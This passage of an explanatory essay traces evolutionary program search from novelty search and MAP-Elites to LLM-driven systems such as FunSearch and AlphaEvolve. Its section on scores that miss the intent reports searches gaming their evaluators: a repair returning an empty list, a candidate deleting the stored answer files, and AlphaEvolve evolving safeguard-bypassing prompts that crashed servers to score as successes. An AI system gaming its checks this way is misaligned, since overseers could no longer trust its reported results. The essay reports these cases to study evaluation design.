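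Geometric semantic genetic programming, which Alberto Moraglio, Krzysztof Krawiec and Colin Johnson introduced in 2012, goes further by combining what programs do instead of their text. In its simplest form, a child's output is a weighted average of its parents' outputs. The parents x + 1 and x² + 1 have errors of 2.5 and 3.0, and the child (x + 1)/2 + (x² + 1)/2 has an error of 1.5. An average can't be further from the right answers than the worse parent, so this kind of crossover never produces a child much worse than both parents, as swapping subtrees can.

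The disadvantage is that each child contains both parents in full, so programs roughly double in size every generation and would be about a million times larger after 20, unless the software stores shared parts only once. Averaging is also natural for numbers but not for programs that sort lists or edit text. The method therefore removes much of the problem in fitting formulas but little of it in general programming.

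### When it helps that nothing changes

Human-written software also tolerates a lot of random editing. *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024) reports an experiment on VIPS, an image-processing program written in C. More than 53 percent of the mutated versions compiled and produced the same output as the original. Some mutations altered data or the flow of control when they ran, but almost none of those located more than 30 function calls deep affected the output.

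This is good evidence against the idea that nearly every random edit breaks a program. It also helps explain why genetic improvement works on existing software. When the aim is speed, an edit that leaves the output unchanged is useful if it also makes the program faster. Langdon and Harman's patch made Bowtie2 much faster while barely changing its matches.

A bug fix has to change the program's output, and the successful systems heavily restrict their edits. GenProg, which McDermott and O'Reilly describe, only copies or deletes whole lines of code, and only in code that the failing test runs. With those limits, it repaired real bugs in web servers, Unix utilities and a media player.

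A program search could use the same approach to speed up its own code, because the old version's output provides an exact test. But to get better at choosing what to try next, it would have to produce different candidates, so the old output would no longer work as a test. The change could be judged only by running many new searches.

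## The view that a fixed goal was the limit

Lexicase selection, subroutines and better-aimed mutations all keep the goal of the search fixed. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that the goal itself often stops a search from succeeding. A fitness function rewards candidates for getting closer to success, but the designs that lead to a successful one may look nothing like it.

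Lehman and Stanley's example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers apart. To get free, the person has to push their fingers together first, which seems to trap them more firmly. Lehman and Stanley call a goal deceptive when its score points a search the wrong way like this, and they use "stepping stones" for the designs a search has to pass through. They expect deception to get worse as goals get more ambitious. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a chapter on the same idea, a more ambitious goal gives less information about which direction to take. Koza's filters were easy in this respect because even a circuit with a single capacitor filtered a little.

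### The maze experiment

Their alternative, which Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had first proposed three years earlier, is novelty search. It ignores the goal and scores a candidate by how much its behavior differs from behavior the search has already produced. If x is the candidate's behavior and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviors on record, the score is

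ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k.

The record consists of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusually novel when they appeared. Suppose the task is to make a two-legged robot walk. At first, falling over in a new way earns a high score. Once the search has found the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall, four that showed the direction of the goal, and a small evolving neural network that steered it. One version scored a robot by the straight-line distance from its final position to the goal. The novelty version defined behavior as the robot's final position, so robots scored well by finishing where few had finished before. A third version assigned random scores. The settings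 were otherwise identical, with up to 250,000 attempts per run.

The medium maze had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, the search had to go through robots that scored much worse before finding one that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
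| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning random scores. But Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, and straight-line distance is a poor score for any maze. The length of the remaining route would have been a good score, but calculating it requires solving the maze first. The experiment is therefore better evidence against plausible-looking scores than against goals. On the most interesting problems, nobody knows the steps that lead to a solution, so a plausible-looking score may be the best available.

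Some evidence suggests that people find stepping stones that goal-driven searches miss. On Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, visitors evolved images by picking the ones they liked from a set of random variations, often starting from someone else's image. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, trace one line of descent from a face through an eye and a frog to a car. Other researchers tried and failed to re-evolve Picbreeder images by rewarding resemblance to them. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, ask whether setting a goal has a hidden drawback in itself. However, Earle and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks and also a goal-driven method, can reproduce the images well if someone fixes the network's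 structure in advance.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search gives no credit for quality. Quality-diversity methods reward both, and the best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. A person chooses a few features in which solutions should differ, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into steps. This makes a grid, in which one cell might be for tall, light robots. After filling some cells with random candidates, the search repeats a short loop:

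1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
2. Measure the copy's performance and features.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

A slow, tall robot therefore never competes with a fast, short one, and it can go on having descendants.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognize patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid's features were a network's connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs with equal budgets, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than a conventional evolutionary search. It also found better individual networks, although the conventional search was designed only to do that. When they traced the ancestry of four good networks, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, which is consistent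 with the stepping-stone argument. They called the data preliminary and thought the task was deceptive, which favors this kind of method.

Such archives are now common in searches where a language model writes the changes. *MadEvolve* (2026) calls them a core component of AlphaEvolve, but recent tests make their value less certain. In *Loreley*, Chen (2026) had AI agents improve the compression software Zstandard, either drawing on a quality-diversity archive or always editing the current best version. After 48 attempts in each of seven paired runs, the archive method was 0.135 percent behind, well within the margin of error. Forty-eight attempts may be too few for an archive to help.

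*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks. The novelty of a model's proposals didn't predict its final performance, and novelty helped only when the search stayed near solutions that already scored well. This is weak evidence against Lehman and Stanley, because the search bred only from the top fifth of its candidates, so a stepping stone with a low score would have had no descendants.

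An archive can also grow without becoming more varied. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model judged whether each new entry was novel. The archive grew throughout the run, but its diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations.

### Systems that invent their own tasks

A grid of fixed features eventually fills up. Researchers call a process open-ended if it can keep producing new and more complex things indefinitely, as life on Earth has done so far. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm meant to do this by generating tasks along with their solutions.

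The tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET starts with a flat course and one walker. When the walker does well enough, POET makes altered copies of the course, perhaps with a wider gap or a higher stump. It keeps a copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are hopeless or trivial. Solving a course takes 230 points. Each course has its own walker, which POET keeps training. From time to time, POET also tests whether a walker from one course does better on another course than that course's own walker.

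Direct training failed on the resulting courses. On three of them, the best of five walkers trained from scratch scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 points. These walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Training a walker on gradually harder versions of the target course also failed for the more difficult courses.

This comparison somewhat favors POET. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. They also gave the gradual method only as much computing as POET had used on the target and its direct ancestors, leaving out the computing used on all of POET's other branches. If someone needed a walker for one particular course, POET might take a long time to generate that course.

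*Enhanced POET* (2020) measures whether the novelty continues. It counts each new course that is neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far, and that some walker eventually solves. For the original POET, the count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds because its courses could contain only a few types of obstacle. The enhanced version generated its terrain with neural networks that could grow, and its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000. A run took 12 days on 750 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* predicts that this count will also flatten eventually, because the walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

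In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) found that the enhanced version slowed down sooner, after about 13,000 rounds. They attributed this to the fixed size of the walkers' neural networks. When those networks could grow too, the count kept rising at a consistent rate. Each run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor-hours, so they tried each method only twice.

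Both slowdowns support the view that representation was the limit, since dropping the fixed goal helped only until the system reached the limits of its obstacles or the walkers' networks. Even a steady rise in the count wouldn't be compounding, because adding the same number every thousand rounds means productivity is constant. The later courses are harder, so the count may understate the system's progress, but it doesn't show the search speeding up.

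### Scores that miss the intent

A search can also reach a fixed goal without doing what anyone wanted. Eurisko's fleets exploited loopholes in the rules of Traveller, and many searches have similarly exploited their fitness functions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move across the ground and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of useful limbs and moved by falling over, and some somersaulted to go further. Sims had to let each creature settle before he measured its speed.

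GenProg, the bug-fixing system, once had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and from then on even broken programs received perfect scores.

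The organizers chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. They think a mismatch between the score and the intent is probably the most common way these searches surprise people. In each of these cases, someone had to notice the problem and correct it, and a search that improved itself unattended would have to manage without that help.

Searches with language models have the same weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe of a known type, then generated and scored about 2,500 designs. This closed about half of the gap in test error between the original probe and the best possible one. The final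 design had a weighted test error of 2.53 percent, compared with 3.53 percent for the standard probe and 2.50 percent for the researchers' own best design.

That is a useful gain, but smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. One reason is that a probe's error depends partly on the random values it starts training with, so a search tends to pick lucky designs. If all 2,500 designs were equally good and their measured errors varied by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best one would still look about 3.5σ better than average. Training each design four times and averaging the results would halve this apparent advantage but take four times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues trained designs several times to reduce the noise. They had also deliberately made the test data different from the data used for scoring, which would shrink the gain even without noise.

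In early runs, Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve a method for writing prompts that get past safeguards. It sometimes exploited a loophole by producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the evaluator counted a missing answer as a success. Such surprises were common, so Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with small runs and tracking extra measures that the search doesn't optimize. They also say that the overhead of building a good evaluator is large.

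### What it costs to score a candidate

A search has to score every candidate, so the time each score takes limits which goals it can use. The table shows how many candidates a system could test in a day if it scored them one at a time.

| Time per score | Example | Candidates per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 microseconds | Massalin's instruction sequences | 4.3 billion |
| 10 minutes | a typical simulated battle in Eurisko | 144 |
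| 80 hours | one of Koza's later circuit runs | 0.3 |

The last row is the one relevant to self-application, because scoring a new version of a search means running it. One run isn't enough, since results vary by chance. If a search succeeds half the time and a change raises this to 55 percent, detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,600 runs of each version. At 80 hours a run, Koza's whole cluster would need 29 years to test that one change. Small test problems take far less computing time, but an improvement on them may not carry over to large ones.

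People often replace a slow test with a simulation, which tends to introduce loopholes. Lehman and colleagues point out that simulated physics rarely matches the real world exactly and evolution can exploit the differences. Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator's errors accumulated during fast movements and gave them free energy.

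Other goals have no score that a computer can calculate. AM used rules of thumb to judge whether a concept was interesting, and Picbreeder relied on its visitors' judgment. Earle and colleagues replaced those visitors with AI models that can interpret images, which is much cheaper, but found the collection made by humans more diverse and evocative.

### Choosing what counts as different

Novelty search drops the goal but still needs human judgment, because someone has to define novelty. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure must suit the problem. Measuring novelty by a robot's final position suited the maze because the goal was itself a position. When they instead defined behavior as distance from the goal, so that all robots equally far away counted as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that what novelty search achieves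 depends on the beliefs of the person using it.

Many researchers also report that novelty search weakens when there are too many ways to be different. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites several studies in which it did poorly because the range of behaviors was vast or included features unrelated to the task. *BR-NS* (2021) notes that most researchers describe behavior with fewer than eight numbers. Yet when Lehman and Stanley used 400 numbers, recording a robot's position 200 times during each attempt, novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. Removing two outer walls hurt the search far more, because robots could then stop at endless new places outside the maze. Most program searches probably resemble the open maze, since a sorting program, for example, can return wrong lists in endless different ways.

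A partial remedy is to let the system determine what counts as different. *Enhanced POET* compares courses by how well the existing walkers do on them, so nobody has to list the features that matter. This produced the same variety as a hand-made measure but took about 80 percent more computing. MAP-Elites still needs people to choose its features, and each added feature multiplies the number of cells to fill. With ten steps per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million, and each evaluation can fill only one. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that the method needs many evaluations.

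The record of discoveries also favors fixed goals. *MadEvolve* lists new ways to multiply matrices, faster sorting, and progress on cap sets (large collections of points with no three in a line), all from searches with exact scores. Novelty search and POET have mostly produced robots that cross mazes and obstacle courses. The comparison is a little unfair, because an exact score also makes a discovery easier to recognize. But the comparison does limit what deception can explain. Searches for circuits and machine code had informative scores and often reached their goals, and their gains still didn't compound.

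## The view that language models removed the old limits

Mutation and crossover produce candidates blindly, and a good score only helps the search decide which ones to keep. The newest explanation for the long stall is that this blind generation was the main obstacle, and that large language models have removed it because they propose the sort of changes a programmer would make.

The case for this view is strong. Eurisko learned from one bad edit not to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Training on published code gives a language model the equivalent of millions of such lessons before the search begins. A model can also make several dependent changes at once, such as adding a variable, setting its first value and using it in a loop. When random edits make these changes one at a time, the half-finished versions are usually broken, so selection can't build up to the complete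 change.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an improvement needs three edits that only work together. If random editing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each edit, it needs about a billion attempts to make all three at once. A model that proposes all three together once in 100 attempts needs about 100.

| Time to score a candidate | Random edits | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 microseconds | 6 hours | 17 minutes |
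| 10 minutes | 19,000 years | 17 hours |

If a single edit were enough and scoring took 20 microseconds, random editing would succeed in 20 milliseconds, before the model finished its first proposal. The model's knowledge is therefore most valuable when an improvement requires several edits and candidates are slow to score. That knowledge could also be a handicap, since a model that learned from human code might suggest only conventional ideas.

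### From code edits to cap sets

Lehman and Stanley, who had proposed novelty search, were also early to this idea. In 2022, they and four colleagues at OpenAI published *Evolution through Large Models*. They trained a language model on commits, which record programmers' changes to code along with short messages explaining them. Given a program and a message such as "Fixed bugs", the model proposed an edit.

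In one test, the researchers put between one and five bugs into a short program that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. As the number of bugs rose, the success rate of classical mutation collapsed, while the model's fell much more gradually. This is what we would expect if the argument were right, although the model had also learned from examples very similar to ordinary bug fixes.

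A harder test used MAP-Elites to evolve Python programs that build walking robots out of weights and springs. Starting from simple hand-written programs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones in a domain the model had not seen in training. After the researchers trained the model further on successful edits, it made better ones, a modest but real case of a search improving its own variation operator.

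Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, applied the idea to open mathematical problems. One was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, each a list of eight digits that can be 0, 1 or 2. A person wrote a fixed program that went through the points in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it completed a line. The model wrote only the short function that assigned the priorities, and its prompt contained earlier versions of that function, sorted by score.

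FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. Representing the set as a program helped a great deal, because a few lines of code can generate a symmetrical set of 512 points. FunSearch also needed around a million proposals, and Google's researchers later reported that larger language models hadn't improved it. At that stage, the number of attempts still seemed to matter more than the quality of each one.

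### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general successor. A run works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, often a naive one, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The person also describes the problem in words and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
2. The software picks a program from an archive as the parent. It puts the parent's code into a prompt, along with the problem description and several other earlier programs with their scores.
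3. A language model proposes an edit, usually by giving the exact lines to find and the lines to replace them with. A fast model, Gemini Flash, supplies many ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The software applies the edit and runs the evaluator. It can start with quick tests, so that bad candidates fail early.
5. Good candidates go into the archive, which combines MAP-Elites with "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high rankings return to the archive.

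Only the second and third steps would have surprised Koza. The prompt contains several programs, so the model can combine their ideas, as crossover was meant to, without pasting code where it makes no sense.

FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve could edit programs of several hundred lines. AlphaEvolve typically needed thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch, and stronger models gave better results. This is good evidence that the model's knowledge now contributed more to the results. The archive still contributed too, since results got worse when Google's researchers removed it and had the model always start from the initial program.

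### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. A numerical search program that AlphaEvolve had evolved found the method; the language model didn't write it out directly. The 15 edits that led to the winning program changed how it chose its starting values, measured its errors and adjusted its guesses.

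Google DeepMind describes Strassen's 1969 method as the previous best "in this setting". The qualification matters because Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that also needs 48 multiplications for this size, and Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970. Both rely on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. To multiply large matrices quickly, a computer divides them into a four-by-four grid of blocks, applies the method to the blocks, then does the same within each block. The blocks are themselves matrices, so Winograd's and Waksman's methods fail there, while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's still work. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs no complex numbers.

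The discovery is therefore a record for methods that can work on blocks, but its practical value is small. A matrix with 4,096 rows allows six levels of blocks, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method would save about 12 percent of the multiplications. Extra additions could easily cancel out that saving.

### Sixty-seven problems

In its first trial on mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on roughly 75 percent of more than 50 open problems and beat it on 20 percent. For instance, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touched a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The previous record was 592.

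*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Terence Tao and three colleagues, extended the trial to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. In search mode, each evolved program is a search that gets a fixed time to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of fast numerical trials. Much of the improvement therefore still comes from blind search, but that search now runs inside programs that the model writes.

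In some cases, AlphaEvolve found a formula that worked for every size of a problem after seeing only small cases. A separate reasoning system proved one of these formulas, and a third system translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. Loopholes remained a problem, and the researchers had to tighten evaluators that accepted constructions with tiny numerical errors.

### From data centers to delivery routes

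Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computers too. Its data centers constantly have to decide which machine should run the next job. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short scoring rule, which Google tested on a simulator with past workloads. If c is the share of a machine's free processors that a job needs, and m is the share of its free memory, the score is

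−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose the job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 free processors and 16 free gigabytes, c and m are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. If another machine has the same number of free processors but only 5 free gigabytes, m is 0.8 and the score is about −4.6. The rule picks the first machine because the second would be left with 6 free processors but only 1 gigabyte of memory. Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that engineers liked it because they could read it. AlphaEvolve also sped up parts of Google's AI software, including a calculation used to train Gemini, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

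A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses well beyond Google's own infrastructure:

| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30 percent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Finding workable settings for a power grid | A neural network's success rate rose from 14 to over 88 percent |
| Simulating molecules on a quantum processor | Circuits with a tenth of the error |
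| Planning delivery routes for FM Logistic | 10.4 percent more efficient than heavily optimized routes |
| Training one of the payments company Klarna's largest models | Twice as fast, with better quality |

AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a memory cache, a job that had taken people months. Like Koza's list, this list leaves out failures. The percentages are hard to compare, since doubling the speed of code that few people had optimized may be easier than improving well-tuned routes by 10 percent. But the range of tasks is already wider than classical genetic programming managed in decades, and companies are using the results.

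### Records for less than thirty dollars

Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, but several groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) applied another open version, OpenEvolve, to a problem from 1951. In the paper's form of the problem, the task is to place as many ones as possible in a grid so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine intersections. The search evolved programs that construct such grids, starting from a program that produced a nearly empty grid.

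The score shows how much design can go into an evaluator. Each program produced two grids. The first earned a point for every 1 it contained, or four points for each if it beat the best total so far. A single forbidden block made its score negative. The second grid, called a prospect, could earn up to half a point even with forbidden blocks, as long as it had fewer than chance would predict. Cramer gave similar partial credit in 1985.

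On an 11-by-21 grid, the search found a valid arrangement with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that more was impossible, so 116 is the exact answer. Bhan and colleagues settled two other sizes in the same way and published the first explicit lower bounds for 41 more sizes. They also tried seven sizes with known answers and reached the optimum for only four, so some of the 41 bounds can probably be improved. Each size cost between $15 and $30.

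Bhan and colleagues found that cheap models could design a basic program, but they needed a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to get close to the limit. This again suggests that the model's ability matters, though they used the stronger model only in the later phases, so the models weren't compared under the same conditions. Three of the seven programs that reached an optimum worked by removing ones at random and greedily adding others, which is another case of blind search inside a program that a model wrote.

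In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite a packing program 14 times on a home computer, for $27.72. The task is to fit a given number of circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Sander beat ten records on Packomania, a website that has collected packings since 1998, but according to the paper's log, the starting program broke all ten before the model had changed a line. Evolution then raised the total score by 1 percent, from 59.39 to 59.98. More than three quarters of the improvement over the old records came from the starting program, so those records were probably weak. At 26 and 32 circles, sizes that AlphaEvolve had also attempted, the search set no records.

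Computer systems have been a more productive area. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve on problems such as spreading the parts of a large AI model evenly over many chips. For under $10, OpenEvolve found a program for this task that ran about five times as fast as the best version they compared it with. Such problems suit the method because a simulator can score each candidate and much of the gain comes from programming techniques in the language model's training data.

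### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a run, so whatever the search learns has to fit into the archive and the prompt. TTT-Discover, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in January 2026, instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts at the problem. The training favors the best attempts over a good average, since a discovery needs only one success.

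One test was a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs as few times as possible. The score is that number of occurrences divided by n, so lower is better. The best human construction had scored 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered that to 0.380924. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, improving on AlphaEvolve's score by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human one. It used an open model much weaker than the best closed ones, and a run cost a few hundred dollars.

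This is self-application in a limited sense, because each round of training can improve the next round's proposals. But the training is specific to one problem, and work on the next problem starts from the original model. AlphaTensor's network had the same limitation, although TTT-Discover at least begins each problem with general knowledge of programming.

### Algorithms from a proof

In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open mathematical problems, including new algorithms for two of the most basic tasks in computing: multiplying large whole numbers and computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. For both, the best known methods took about n log n steps for an input of length n. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999.

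The proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm is the best answer so far to the worry that language models can only suggest conventional ideas. David Harvey, who co-discovered the n log n method, explains in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that experts widely believed n log n to be optimal. A model that only repeated expert opinion would have been unlikely to search for a faster method.

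On November 24, OpenAI went much further with the Fourier transform. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can do substantially better. The result applies to linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The faster method processes many inputs together. It uses a fairly simple polynomial to predict nearly all of the output, then corrects the few places, identifiable in advance, where the prediction fails. A computer has checked the proof. With a million samples, n log n is roughly 20 million operations and n√(log n) is roughly 4.5 million, so the saving could be at most four- or fivefold, and the theory ignores overhead such as moving data.

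The same release settled how fast the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices must grow with their size. For matrices with n rows, AlphaEvolve's 48-step method needs about n^2.79 multiplications, and the best theoretical methods had reached about n^2.37. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the true exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. The proof established this limit for all methods, a broader result than AlphaEvolve's improvement to one method for one size of grid.

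The available evidence suggests that these algorithms did not come from an evolutionary search, though they would be the field's greatest success if they had. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an unreleased model and puts the average amount of computing at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. It doesn't mention a population or an archive. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) conclude in *On mass-produced math* that the average amount of computing rules out swarms of 10,000 agents.

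OpenAI has not said whether the Fourier and multiplication algorithms were among those typical results. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the 372 problems, and that at least one major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure. Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had produced its proofs in one attempt or through many rounds of revision. The October description doesn't cover the November results.

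The algorithms also indicate that the model must have been guided by reasoning about the mathematics, whatever procedure OpenAI put around it. AlphaEvolve's evaluator runs each candidate program and measures how well it does, but no measurement could have detected October's improvement. With the exponent that Aaronson gives, and ignoring all other overhead, saving 1 percent would require an input so long that log n is a number with about 43 billion digits. A search that timed programs would have had no difference to select for.

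A model can still try and abandon many approaches during three hours of work. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and fewer than one in ten led to a published result. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models partly by rewarding successful attempts. So trial and selection probably played a part, but they happened inside the model and its training instead of in a population of programs. If so, evolutionary loops like AlphaEvolve's may turn out to be a way to get more from models that can't yet solve a problem directly.

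### What users still have to provide

Like earlier searches, these loops need a score that a computer can calculate, so they are still useful mainly where someone can write an automatic evaluator.

The model may also be poor at writing the kind of program the task needs. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, argue that language models struggle to write a complete optimizer for hard packing problems. They instead asked for three smaller functions that create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement and disturb it. A fixed program then alternated between disturbing and improving the arrangement. The task was to pack 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon.

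| Method | Side of the outer hexagon |
|---|---|
| Best human packing | 3.9434 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 |
| Evolving a complete program, in Kravatskiy and colleagues' own test | 3.9296 |
| Commercial optimization software | 3.9249 |
| Evolving three functions | 3.9245 |

The same three functions also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without further evolution, while the complete program produced overlapping hexagons when run for 12. This resembles Lenat's experience, since a person improved the search by dividing the code into smaller parts with known roles. The records for 17 and 23 hexagons came only after a person edited the evolved code.

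The starting program can matter as much as the edits. In *Evolution through Large Models*, how well a run did depended partly on which hand-written program it started from, and Sander's circle packings are an extreme case of this dependence. A run can still succeed from a weak start, as Bhan and colleagues' nearly empty grids show.

Runs also stagnate. Sander's first five rounds cost $4.96 and raised the total score by 0.57, while the next nine cost $22.76 and raised it by 0.02, so each unit of improvement cost about 130 times as much. The packings may have been close to the best possible, but a user who doesn't know the optimum can't easily tell whether a search is finished or stuck. When Sander tried the system on a different type of optimization problem, the model failed to produce usable code 75 percent of the time.

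Reports of how much work it takes to set up a search differ widely. Google DeepMind says it prepared most of its first mathematical experiments in hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve who spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and finding scores that led to valid solutions. Both accounts are plausible. Sphere packing comes with an exact goal, but scientists often discover that they left out a requirement only when the search returns a useless result that scores well.

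## How much of the gain comes from the search and how much from people

Koza thought that the people who used genetic programming contributed very little to its results. In *Routine high-return human-competitive machine learning* (2003), he argued that the method gave a high return. He defined return as what the automated method delivers divided by the intelligence a person supplies for that particular problem, and called it the "artificial-to-intelligence" ratio. Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built an Invention Machine* (2006) went further and said the method solved complex engineering problems with "virtually no human guidance".

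Neither quantity in Koza's ratio has a unit, so the ratio isn't really a measurement. Its value also depends on what counts as human input. To get a high-pass filter after the low-pass one, his group changed only the score, which is very little work for a useful circuit. But the group had already designed the instructions for building circuits, and other people had written the simulator. Lenat counted much more of this kind of work when he split the credit for Eurisko's fleet 60/40, although the split was only a guess.

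A control experiment keeps everything that people provided (the representation, the evaluator and the budget) and replaces the search with a simpler method, called a baseline. If the results stay the same, the elaborate parts of the search weren't needed to get them. Researchers have made this comparison in three periods, usually some years after a system became famous, and each time a simpler method did about as well.

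### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg's best-known test covered 105 bugs in eight open-source programs, including PHP, Python and the network analyzer Wireshark. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported that it fixed 55 of them at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time per fix. The work won a bronze medal for human-competitive results, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award 2012 Humies Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*.

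GenProg's patches only delete statements or copy in others from elsewhere in the same program. To focus on code likely to contain the bug, GenProg is ten times as likely to change a statement that runs only in failing tests as one that also runs in passing tests. A patch's score is the number of tests the patched program passes, with the originally failing tests counting double. Crossover joins the edits from two patches into one list and keeps each edit with a probability of one half.

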